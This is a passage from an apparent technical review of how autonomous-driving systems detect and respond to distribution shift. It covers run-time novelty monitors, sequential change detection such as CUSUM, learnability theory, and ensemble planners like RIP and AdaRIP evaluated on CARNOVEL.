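Of these benchmarks, only Shifts and CARNOVEL, the simulated benchmark by Filos and colleagues, measure whether a system recognises shift. Shifts uses retention curves and a test of whether uncertainty separates familiar from shifted scenes, while CARNOVEL scores recognition, recovery and adaptation separately. The other planning suites score only what the car does. In the new German cities, a planner that stopped because it had recognised an unfamiliar situation would get the same low progress score as one that stopped because its rules had failed. Fail2Drive does reward stopping at a blocked road, but a car can stop there without recognising that the obstacle is unusual.

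None of the other suites measures adaptation during use. Their models are fixed before the test begins, and the extra training styles in navdream only prepare a model for shift beforehand. The tests are also short. A Shifts scene gives the model five seconds of traffic before it has to predict, and a run in the German cities lasts 15 seconds. An adaptation routine that took ten seconds to work would be too late for the first and would have only five seconds to help in the second. Measuring adaptation would require longer drives in which conditions change and then change back, like the continuous sequences in the SHIFT perception dataset, but with a planner controlling the car.

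## Recognising a shift while driving

A planner that stops in an unfamiliar street may have recognised a problem or may be stuck. A run-time monitor is a program that runs alongside the driving system and raises an alarm when the system's output may be unreliable.

### From features to a response

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) built a typical monitor for VAD, an end-to-end planner that turns camera images into a path for the next three seconds. At each frame, the monitor copies features, the internal values that the network computes from the image. One version averages the front-camera features over the whole image to get 1,024 numbers, then compresses these to 128.

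The monitor next turns the features into a score. Advani and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture, a probability density made of several bell-shaped clusters, to the features of the training frames. The score is the negative logarithm of this density at the new frame's features, so it is high when few training frames had similar features.

The monitor raises a warning when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on familiar frames, which fixes the false-positive rate at 1%. Advani and colleagues instead chose the value that best separated good plans from bad ones in training scenes they had kept out of the fitting. They held out whole scenes because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and splitting them between the fitting and held-out data would have made the monitor look better than it was.

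The alarm must then lead to a response. Malinin and colleagues suggest extra caution or a call to a remote operator. The right alarm threshold depends on the response, since a false alarm that makes the car slow down delays it by a few seconds, while one that makes it stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

### The main scores

A classifier produces a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The simplest score is one minus the largest of these:

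$$s_{\text{MSP}} = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so even the tiger in Fishyscapes got a confident label. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so it ignores their overall level. Logits of (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give a top probability of 79%, although the network responded much more strongly to the second input.

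The energy score keeps that information:

$$s_{\text{energy}} = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The energy is −2.2 for the first set of logits and −12.2 for the second, and a lower value counts as more familiar. But ordinary training does not teach a network to respond weakly to unfamiliar things. A brightly striped object that resembles several classes may get a lower energy than a pedestrian at dusk. Neither score applies directly to a planner that outputs a path, because a path has no classes.

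The Mahalanobis distance works on features instead:

$$s_{\text{Mah}} = \min_c\,(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c).$$

Here $f$ is the feature vector of the new frame, $\mu_c$ is the average vector for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 in a feature with a standard deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score, while a deviation of 0.5 in one with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 25. The formula assumes that each class forms a single ellipse-shaped cloud, and a Gaussian mixture relaxes this assumption. Neither method can detect a novelty that the network's features don't capture; for example, a network trained to find cars may have no feature that distinguishes a sofa from a patch of dark road.

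Ensemble disagreement needs several networks, trained on the same task from different random starting points. For $M$ networks with outputs $\hat y_m$ and average $\bar y$, it is

$$s_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat y_m - \bar y \rVert^2.$$

Disagreement among an ensemble of $M$ networks is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of training experience and which more data could reduce. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) compares an epistemic score with one based on predicted noise and one based on density, for a vehicle whose training data never included failures. The epistemic score had the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for safe and unsafe cases. The density score did poorly when it used only the vehicle's situation and not its next action. However, an ensemble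 takes $M$ times the computation of a single network, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. RIP, a planner covered in the next section, applies ensemble disagreement to the likelihood of candidate plans.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input with an encoder $E$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $D$:

$$s_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2.$$

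The network's reconstruction error is meant to show how unfamiliar an input is, but it also depends on how complicated the input is. A blank wall across the road is unfamiliar but easy to reconstruct, while a crowded market street is hard to reconstruct even if the training data contained hundreds of similar streets.

### A test on trajectories

*Forecasting the Past* uses a trajectory predictor's own task to monitor it. A prediction error would be a natural warning sign, but the true future is unknown at the time. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis therefore split the recorded past of a vehicle in two. A new decoder, attached to the frozen encoder of the predictor, forecasts the later half from the earlier half, and its loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ measures how badly it does. The score is the size of the gradient of that loss,

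$$S = \lVert \nabla_{h_L} \mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \rVert_2,$$

where $h_L$ is the input to the decoder's last layer. It measures how strongly the network's internal description of the scene would have to change to fit what the vehicle actually did.

The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the chance that a random shifted scene scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. On the Shifts dataset, which includes new cities and weather, the gradient score reached 71.0%. The best earlier method, a Gaussian mixture on the predictor's features, reached 56.8%. The loss reached 51.0% and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder 50.0%, which supports the worry about complicated inputs.

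The team also removed right turns, left turns or fast drives from the Argoverse dataset before training and tried to detect them afterwards. The AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for fast drives, compared with 61.0%, 55.2% and 70.8% for the best of three standard novelty detectors. The removed manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the result on the Shifts dataset. The team attributes this to poor convergence after so much training data was removed. An alarm set for large gradients would have missed many of these cases, and an engineer would have needed examples of the shift to discover the mistake.

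An AUROC of 71% is also far too low for a usable alarm. If the scores for familiar and shifted scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of familiar scenes detects only about 6% of shifted ones.

### Why no detector works everywhere

A result in learning theory suggests that this dependence on the kind of shift is not just a matter of immature methods. Fang (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when a learner that sees only familiar data can find a good detector for unfamiliar data. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the family of available detectors, and let $R_D(h)$ be the average cost of detector $h$'s mistakes when $D$ is the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs met in use. From a training sample $S$ of $n$ familiar examples, an algorithm $A$ picks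 the detector $A(S)$. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every mix $D$ in the set under consideration. In words, with enough data the algorithm comes close to the best detector in the family, whichever unfamiliar inputs turn up.

A detector can't learn to recognise shifts reliably if it could face every possible mix of familiar and unfamiliar frames. One reason is that the two kinds can overlap, as when the same grey frame could be an ordinary dusk or the start of an unfamiliar kind of fog. Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. For example, two detectors might agree on every daytime training frame, but one accepts dusk and rejects hail, while the other does the opposite. Nobody can tell from the training data which one the car will need.

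Fang and colleagues prove that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detectors built from fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, but it can produce so many different images that the result is little practical help. They also find cases where detection is learnable, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every case.

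Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this picture too pessimistic. The definition above is uniform, meaning that one rate $\epsilon(n)$ must cover every case. If the amount of data needed may vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive. This improves the theory but helps less with an unannounced shift, because an engineer who doesn't know which case will arise can't tell whether the data already collected are enough. In practice, a monitor's specification should name the shifts it is meant to detect.

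### From frames to streams

At ten frames a second, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate produces 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring three high scores in a row would cut this to about one in 28 hours if frames were independent, but low sun that raises the score in one frame usually raises it in the next. The rule also misses a weak but persistent rise in the score that rarely crosses the threshold.

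CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up evidence over time instead. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work on sequential statistics, gives the procedure as

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + Z_n), \qquad Z_n = \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

$X_n$ is the monitor's score at frame $n$, $f_0$ is the distribution of scores in familiar conditions and $f_1$ is their distribution after the shift. On a familiar road $Z_n$ is negative on average, so the sum stays near zero. After the shift $Z_n$ is positive on average, and the sum rises until it crosses a threshold $a$ and triggers the alarm. The sum cannot fall below zero, so negative values from an hour of familiar road do not accumulate and delay the next alarm.

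A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay, and Lorden showed in 1971 that no method can escape this trade-off. Suppose a monitor must run for at least $\gamma$ frames on average between false alarms. For large $\gamma$, its worst-case average delay in frames is then at least about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{I}, \qquad I = \int f_1(x) \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx.$$

$I$ is the average information that one frame supplies about the shift, measured in nats. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in generated text, explains the bound as the number of frames the monitor needs, at $I$ nats per frame, to collect the $\ln\gamma$ nats required before it may stop. CUSUM reaches the bound in the limit of rare false alarms. Lorden took the worst case over everything that came before the change. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change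 Detection* (2026), a survey, a similar bound holds for Moshe Pollak's milder measure, which averages over what came before.

At ten frames a second, one false alarm in 100 hours means $\gamma = 3.6$ million, so $\ln\gamma$ is 15.1. For one false alarm an hour, $\ln\gamma$ is 10.5. The table gives the resulting delays and how far a car travels in that time at 15 metres per second (54 km/h).

| Information per frame | Delay at one false alarm in 100 hours | Distance | Delay at one false alarm an hour | Distance |
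|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 30 s | 453 m | 21 s | 315 m |
| 0.31 nats | 4.9 s | 74 m | 3.4 s | 51 m |
| 1 nat | 1.5 s | 23 m | 1.0 s | 16 m |

Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only about 30%, while a twentyfold increase in information shortens it by 95%. Improving the score therefore reduces the delay much more than loosening the threshold. Under the same assumption of equal bell curves, the middle row corresponds to an AUROC of 71%, the gradient score's result on Shifts. An AUROC of 56.8% corresponds to 0.03 nats and a delay of over 50 seconds.

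These are best cases because they assume that $f_1$ is known, which it isn't in an unannounced shift. Engineers can design for the smallest change worth detecting, but they may guess wrong. Suppose familiar scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the engineers design for a shift that raises the mean to 2. Then $Z_n = 2X_n - 2$. If a real shift raises the mean to only 0.8, $Z_n$ still averages −0.4, and the alarm may not sound for a very long time. Engineers also don't know in advance which sensor will be affected. *Beyond boundaries* describes tests that search over subsets of data streams for the subset with the strongest evidence of a shift, which would keep five clean cameras from diluting the signal from one with a dirty lens.

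### When frames resemble each other

The table also treats frames as independent. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) reports that the bound survives for dependent data as long as the average log-likelihood ratio settles to a constant. What counts then is the information in each frame given all the earlier ones. In the version by Tze Leung Lai, which *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) sets out, the ratio becomes

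$$Z_n = \ln \frac{f_1(X_n \mid X_1,\dots,X_{n-1})}{f_0(X_n \mid X_1,\dots,X_{n-1})}.$$

Correlation between frames delays the detection of a shift that slowly raises a score's average. In the simplest model, where each value has a correlation of $\rho$ with the one before, each frame supplies only $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ of the information that an independent frame would. With $\rho = 0.9$ that is about 5%, so a frame that would supply 1 nat if independent supplies only 0.05, and the detection delay grows from 1.5 seconds to 29. Filming at 100 frames a second would not help much, since the extra frames would mostly repeat one another. A sudden jump is easier to detect because it stands out from the frames around it.

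Ignoring the correlation between frames also leads engineers to underestimate the false alarm rate. A long tunnel can raise the score for hundreds of consecutive frames, and CUSUM adds these scores up as if they were independent.

Lai's theory assumes that the ratio does not depend on when the change began, but the signal from an approaching object grows with every frame after the object appears. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* points out that the standard results may not hold in this case. Thickening fog presumably poses the same problem.

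### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale does not require a guess about $f_1$. It tests whether the frames so far are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. For each new frame, the monitor computes a p-value $p_n$, the share of frames so far, including the new one, whose score is at least as high as the new frame's (with ties broken at random). If the frames are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

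The monitor then bets against this. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at every frame by $g(p_n)$, where $g$ is a non-negative function whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. One choice is $g(p) = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and one of 1 halves it. Without a shift, the capital is not expected to grow, whichever such function is used, and the chance that it ever reaches $C$ is at most $1/C$ by Ville's inequality. A monitor that sounds the alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over a drive of any length, whereas CUSUM's guarantee covers only the average time between false alarms.

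With this $g$, the capital shrinks by about 18% per frame on a familiar road, so the test can be slow to detect a later shift. After one minute without a shift, it would take at least 75 frames with p-values of 0.01 to raise the capital to 100. In practice it would take more, because the shifted frames join the comparison set and make later ones look normal. Engineers can set a minimum for the capital, as CUSUM does for its sum, but they then lose the lifetime guarantee.

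A more basic weakness is that video frames are not exchangeable even on an ordinary drive, because their order matters. A trip from the town centre to the suburbs is enough to make the capital grow. The test is better suited to data in which each item is a whole drive, where it can detect slower changes, such as a difference between this month's roads and last month's.

### Unusual inputs and imminent errors

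All these methods detect that something has changed, but safety depends on whether the car is about to drive badly. A change can occur without making the car drive badly. For example, a policy that Mallak and Maalouf trained on summer roads drove almost perfectly in snow.

Advani and colleagues directly tested the connection between novelty and failure on 5,119 validation frames from nuScenes. They counted a frame as a failure if VAD's path averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's over three seconds, or led to a collision that the human's path avoided. VAD failed in 31% of frames. They compared novelty scores from a Gaussian mixture, which uses no failure labels, with small networks trained on examples of VAD's failures.

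| What the monitor sees | Kind of monitor | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Front-camera features | novelty | 0.500 |
| Features of the overhead map | novelty | 0.526 |
| Car's own motion and route command | trained on failures | 0.753 |
| Planned path and route command | trained on failures | 0.815 |
| Planner's internal features | trained on failures | 0.844 |
| Car's motion, planned path and route command | trained on failures | 0.900 |
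| All of the above except camera and map features | trained on failures | 0.890 |

Novelty was almost useless here. The best monitor used none of the network's internal features, and adding them brought no measurable gain. If the car rejected the 20% of plans that this monitor rated riskiest, the failure rate among the rest would fall from 31% to 17%.

Novelty scores predicted failures better for LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images, than for VAD. A failure meant an average error of more than half a metre in lane position. The best novelty score had an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.780 for a monitor trained on internal features and 0.825 for one that used only the finished map. That novelty score kept some information about where each feature lay in the scene, whereas a version that averaged the features over each whole image reached only 0.636. Both of VAD's novelty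 scores also used whole-scene averages, so their AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526 may understate what a better novelty score could achieve.

Another reason not to dismiss novelty on this evidence is that the validation drives come from the same dataset as the training drives, so they contain little shift to detect. The monitors trained on failures also benefited from this similarity, since they are learned models too. Nobody knows how well they would work in a city or a storm that was new to both them and VAD. Advani and colleagues say that their comparison needs repeating under shift. An earlier study of trajectory prediction, which they cite, found that density scores were better at detecting new scenarios, while trained monitors were better at predicting errors.

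The trained monitors' high scores are also partly due to easy cases. When failure meant a heading more than 10 degrees off the human's, the route command alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.795, because VAD rarely made this error on straight roads and often made it in turns. Among sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. For plans that came within a metre of another road user, which is the failure that matters most, the AUROC was only about 0.70, with or without internal features. All the tests were open-loop.

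*Forecasting the Past* reports a much closer link between novelty and danger. Its monitor was trained on 10,000 collision-free drives in a simple motorway simulator, then scored 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 drives that were one second from a crash. The AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% at junctions and 95.8% at roundabouts, while an autoencoder reached 64.3% at junctions. The near-crashes were almost bound to look unusual because the training drives had none, whereas many unusual things on a real road are harmless. One second is also little warning, since a car travelling at 15 metres per second has only 15 metres left in which to brake.

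### Checking the plan

Some recent monitors check whether the planned path is safe rather than whether the scene is novel. *Argus* (2025) checks the paths of an end-to-end system for hazards and hands control to a separate module when it classifies the car's state as unsafe. Added to the planners TCP, UniAD and VAD, it prevented 64% of violations and raised the driving score by 150% on average. *AutoAgent0* (2026) similarly uses a rule-based verifier to test every plan the planner proposes against safety criteria. If none passes, a recovery policy writes and revises its own plan. Additional perception tools give the verifier evidence that the planner may have lacked.

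If a monitor relies on the same perception as the planner, a lorry hidden by fog is missing from both, and a path straight through it passes the check. Independent evidence about the scene helps more in this case than a stricter rule.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors driving models that write out their reasoning, and compares the planned path with the manoeuvre the text describes. A mismatch, such as a path that turns left after the text announced a stop, can serve as a warning even if the monitor has no information about what familiar roads look like. Agreement is less reassuring, because the path and the text can both be wrong. At Fail2Drive's painted wall, SimLingo's path and description both followed the photograph, so a consistency check might well have found nothing wrong.

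## Planning by model disagreement and asking an expert for help

In 2020, Filos and colleagues used disagreement among the models in an ensemble both to raise an alarm and to guide a car's choice of path, in a method called robust imitative planning (RIP). An extension, AdaRIP, asks an expert for help when the disagreement is large and learns from the answer.

### How RIP scores a plan

Each model in RIP assigns a likelihood to any plan $y$, a list of the car's future positions $s_1, \dots, s_T$, given the observed scene $x$:

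$$q(y \mid x;\theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}(s_t;\ \mu_t, \Sigma_t).$$

The network computes the mean $\mu_t$ and spread $\Sigma_t$ of each position from the scene and the positions before it. A plan's first few positions therefore determine which later ones are likely, so the model can give high likelihoods to both a left and a right turn at a junction. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise the likelihood of the paths an expert driver took.

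An earlier planner, the deep imitative model (DIM), uses one such network. RIP trains $K$ of them, each from a different random start and on a different random resample of the drives. Its measure of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of a plan's log-likelihood across the models,

$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q(y \mid x;\theta_k)\big].$$

To choose a plan, RIP combines the models' log-likelihoods into one score and adds a term for the destination:

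$$y^* = \arg\max_y\ \Big[\bigoplus_k \log q(y \mid x;\theta_k)\Big] + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y).$$

The last term is high when the plan ends near the goal $\mathcal{G}$, which a navigation system supplies. The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for one of two rules for combining the $K$ log-likelihoods. The worst-case rule, an idea from robust control, takes the lowest, and the averaging rule takes the mean.

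RIP searches for the best plan by gradient ascent, adjusting the plan's positions step by step to raise its score. Filos and colleagues also tried picking from a fixed library of 64 typical paths. This was 20 times faster and worked as well on familiar roads but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, presumably because the library contained only the kinds of path needed on the training roads.

### Three plans and three models

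Suppose a car trained only on ordinary junctions reaches a roundabout and considers three plans that all end equally close to the goal. The table gives invented log-likelihoods, where values closer to zero are better.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight over the central island | −1 | −10 | −10 | −7 | −10 | 18 |
| B: quickly round, close to the kerb | −2 | −2 | −8 | −4 | −8 | 8 |
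| C: slowly round the middle of the lane | −5 | −6 | −4 | −5 | −6 | 0.67 |

A car with only model 1 would drive over the island. The averaging rule chooses plan B, and the worst-case rule chooses plan C.

Caution seems right in this example, but the worst-case rule can let a single bad model rule out a good plan. If model 3 is wrong about plan B, the car is slow for no reason. The averaging rule is also fairly cautious, because it averages log-likelihoods. Averaging the likelihoods themselves would select plan A, which would score 0.12 against 0.09 for plan B, because the very low likelihoods from models 2 and 3 would barely affect the average.

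RIP calculates the variance only for the plan it has chosen. With an alarm threshold of 5, the averaging planner would raise an alarm for plan B, while the worst-case planner would follow plan C without one. The car following plan C may get round safely, but it has not recognised the shift. There would also be no alarm if all three models gave the chosen plan a log-likelihood of −30, because the variance would be zero even though the plan is very unlike expert driving under each of them.

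### CARNOVEL

Existing tests in the CARLA simulator were too easy to show how well a planner handles shift. Planners trained in one CARLA town, Town01, had success rates of almost 100% on the CARLA Challenge in another, Town02. Filos and colleagues therefore created CARNOVEL, in which planners learn from CARLA's rule-based autopilot in Town01 and are then tested on turns at unusual angles, a busy town, hills and roundabouts. CARNOVEL has 27 routes, with ten runs on each. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination without an infraction.

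The detection score is the correlation between a planner's uncertainty and its infractions, calculated using four-second windows. The recovery score counts only manoeuvres in novel scenes where planners without an uncertainty estimate fail. Unlike the recovery rate defined earlier, it involves no change to the model. The adaptation score measures how much success improves as an expert provides more demonstrations.

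The table gives success rates.

| Planner | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL (cloning with route commands) | 65.7% | 5.5% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| LbC (camera) | 0.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 8.0% |
| LbC (exact simulator state) | 2.9% | 65.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| DIM (one model) | 74.3% | 47.1% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, best-case rule | 68.6% | 50.9% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
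| RIP, averaging | 84.3% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| RIP, worst case | 87.1% | 62.7% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The best-case rule gives a plan the highest score that any model assigns to it. It serves as a control for RIP because it uses the same kind of ensemble but combines the scores optimistically. It succeeded on 6% of roundabout runs, compared with 42% for the worst-case rule. This is good evidence that the gain came from how RIP handles disagreement, and not just from having more networks.

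The evidence does not favour either of RIP's two rules. On hills, averaging succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the worst-case rule in 35. On roundabouts, averaging succeeded in 19 of 50 runs and the worst-case rule in 21, so even the better rule failed in 58% of runs. These runs cover only four hill routes and five roundabout routes, so one difficult route can change which rule does better.

A higher success rate also did not always mean fewer infractions. On abnormal turns, the averaging planner had 7.9 infractions per kilometre, while DIM had 5.6. (The heading of the published table makes these values a thousand times smaller, but the text gives them per kilometre, which fits the failure rates on such short routes much better.)

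Filos and colleagues also tested RIP open-loop on real recordings from nuScenes. In Boston, the average error of a single predicted path was 3.64 metres for DIM and 3.29 for the worst-case rule. They could not control how the dataset was split, so they do not claim that this test involved a shift.

### Disagreement as a warning

To test whether uncertainty gives warning of an accident, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes for each method that ended in a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. They found that RIP's variance was a useful detector, but that DIM's negative log-likelihood, which is high when its one model rates a plan as unlikely, could not detect the crashes. A car at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres in four seconds, which is enough to stop on a dry road.

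This comparison changes both the number of models and the quantity measured. The scenes also differ, because they come from each method's own crashes. Crash scenes alone are not enough to calculate a false-alarm rate, because that depends on how often the variance is just as high on uneventful drives.

Malinin and colleagues tested a version of RIP, adapted to predict the paths of other vehicles, on the Shifts dataset. They varied the type of network, the number of models and the way of combining scores. In new cities, an ensemble of five behaviour-cloning models had an average error of 1.30 metres, compared with 1.41 for a single model, when both weighted their predictions by confidence. But the AUROC for telling shifted scenes from familiar ones was between 47% and 55% in every version. Going from one model to five usually lowered the AUROC slightly, and the only increase was less than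 one percentage point.

These scores were either the mean log-likelihood or the mean minus the standard deviation across models, not the variance that Filos and colleagues had proposed. Including the standard deviation made little difference, which is a bad sign for disagreement as a detector but not a direct test of it. *Forecasting the Past* lists the same RIP figures beside the 71.0% of its own gradient score, so its comparison has the same limitation.

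### AdaRIP

RIP's caution was often not enough, as the roundabouts showed. Filos and colleagues therefore extended it into AdaRIP, which can also ask an expert for help. AdaRIP repeats the following steps as the car drives.

1. RIP chooses a plan and calculates its variance.
2. If the variance is below a threshold $\tau$, the car follows the plan.
3. If the variance is above $\tau$, AdaRIP asks an expert for a plan, and the car follows that one instead.
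4. AdaRIP stores the scene together with the expert's plan and updates the models on the stored examples.

DAgger also retrains a policy on an expert's labels, but AdaRIP requests labels only where its models disagree, so it should need much less of the expert's time. On the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP had done worst, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. In some examples, the planner without adaptation detected the shift but failed to recover, while AdaRIP asked for help and then produced confident, safe plans.

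The loop's first assumption is that the expert answers at once. In the experiments, the expert was CARLA's autopilot, and the simulator could wait for its answer. If a person needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a real car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. A driver could respond faster, but only if already watching the road, and a robotaxi with nobody on board would need remote assistance. A real vehicle therefore also needs a safe action to take while it waits. Filos and colleagues mention defaulting to a safe policy as an alternative to asking the driver, but AdaRIP's algorithm includes only the query.

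Setting the threshold is a second difficulty. Filos and colleagues use validation data to set it for a chosen rate of false negatives, which are failures without an alarm. Suppose the variance before crashes in the validation data follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A threshold of about 5 then misses 5% of crashes. If a new kind of shift causes crashes at an average variance of 6, with the same standard deviation, that threshold misses about 38% of them. A false-negative target also doesn't limit unnecessary calls to the expert.

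In the CARNOVEL experiments, engineers set the variance threshold using RIP's record of crashes on CARNOVEL itself. The car received no signal when a shift began, but the engineers had already seen how such shifts affected the variance, which they could not do for a shift they did not anticipate.

The loop also works best if a model keeps its old skills as it learns new ones. Filos and colleagues concede that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples damages performance on old ones. They left both problems to future work. The adaptation score would not detect forgetting, because it measures success on the new task. A car that had learned roundabouts would need to be tested again in Town01 to check that it could still handle ordinary junctions.

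### When the models agree and are wrong

AdaRIP requests help only when its models disagree. If they all make the same mistake, AdaRIP doesn't call the expert, so it gets no demonstration and the mistake remains. It can therefore adapt only to shifts that raise the variance across its models, although Filos and colleagues write that it "can adapt to any distribution shift".

The models may make the same mistakes because they learn from the same drives. For example, all of them can learn the shortcut "brake when stationary", even if they start from different random initialisations. Training different kinds of network may not help either. Four systems with different designs all scored zero in Fail2Drive's painted-wall scenario.

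Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) found in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* that RIP often stood still. They tested planners in CARLA on 100 tasks in the training town and 100 in Town02. A task counted as a failure if the car hit another car or was almost motionless for at least 15 seconds before time ran out.

| Planner | Town01: stood still | Town01: collided | Town02: stood still | Town02: collided |
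|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM's path at constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| DIM | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| Causal Imitative Model | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |

In tests by Samsami and colleagues, RIP failed in 77% of tasks in Town01 and 83% in Town02, worse than both DIM (65% and 74%) and a car that never changed speed. RIP's caution could explain why it stood still more often than DIM in Town02, but not why it collided more often in Town01. In CARNOVEL's busy town, both of RIP's rules had beaten DIM by more than 15 points. Samsami and colleagues were testing a rival method on different routes, so their result does not overturn the earlier one, but it casts doubt on RIP's advantage in traffic.

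Samsami and colleagues' own planner keeps DIM's path and sets the speed separately, using two features selected from a list of 128. Both describe nearby cars, mainly those in front. The researchers attribute the improvement to removing shortcuts, but most of it must have come from other parts of the design. A version that used all 128 features failed in only 22% of tasks in Town01 and 42% in Town02, compared with 20% and 38% for the full method.

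Model disagreement can also fail to reveal hidden road users. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) describes a driving system that trains an ensemble to predict its next observation and uses the models' disagreement to measure uncertainty. The paper cautions that a vehicle hidden from view may cause no disagreement if the visible traffic is easy to predict. For example, every model might correctly predict an empty street beside a parked van until a cyclist rides out from behind it.

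### Replies to the objection

One response is to make the models more different from one another, which helps only if they also respond differently to the new conditions. Malinin and colleagues cite research in which networks trained from separate random starts found more varied solutions than Monte Carlo dropout did. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times with random parts switched off and treats the spread of the results as uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues tested ensembles that combined both techniques, and the best reached an AUROC of only 54.5% for detecting shift.

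An imperfect warning can still be useful. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) found that dropout-based uncertainty was strongly related to failure in simulation. The study sorted about 113,000 episodes on 10,000 held-out maps into ten equal groups by uncertainty. The share of episodes that ended in a collision, off the road or short of the destination rose from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. When uncertainty was converted into a failure probability, using a simple conversion fitted on training maps, the predictions were off by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

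Even so, the least uncertain group contained over 100 failures, and 85% of the episodes in the most uncertain group ended without failure. A system that called an expert for every episode in the most uncertain group would usually do so unnecessarily. Slowing down would be a more proportionate response. The held-out maps were presumably similar in kind to the training maps, so the result is better evidence that uncertainty identifies difficult situations than that it identifies distribution shift. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that uncertainty estimates can be poorly calibrated under distribution shift.

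Another approach gives the planner more information about the road, so that it depends less on its models' predictions. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) splits the task into separate modules. One predicts several possible goals a short distance ahead, and another plans how to reach them using a model of how the car moves. The planner describes each goal relative to a smooth curve through the route's waypoints, so the input already includes the shape of a roundabout.

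On CARNOVEL, this planner succeeded on 80% of roundabout runs and 100% of hill runs. In the busy town it succeeded on 76%, compared with 63% for worst-case RIP, but committed more infractions per kilometre (5.5 against 3.2). RIP did slightly better on abnormal turns (87% against 83%). The comparison uses RIP's scores from the 2020 paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. Still, the planner doubled the success rate on roundabouts, a large improvement, without an ensemble or an expert. It would presumably help less where the waypoints are wrong, such as at new roadworks.

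### Acting on uncertainty without an expert

A car can respond to high uncertainty without asking an expert for help. The 2026 survey describes fallback planners that brake conservatively or keep to the lane by fixed rules when confidence is low. However, emergency braking that triggers too often can lead to rear-end collisions.

*Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* proposes a system that learns from expert drives a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and a reward model, which scores them. When the basic policy begins to fail, the system uses both models to search for corrective actions without further human supervision. But the models learn from the same demonstrations as the policy, so their predictions may also be unreliable on an unfamiliar road.

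Planners like RIP are also much more expensive to deploy because they require training several models, according to *Mimir* (2025). *GameFormer* (2023) trained six models for its worst-case RIP baseline.

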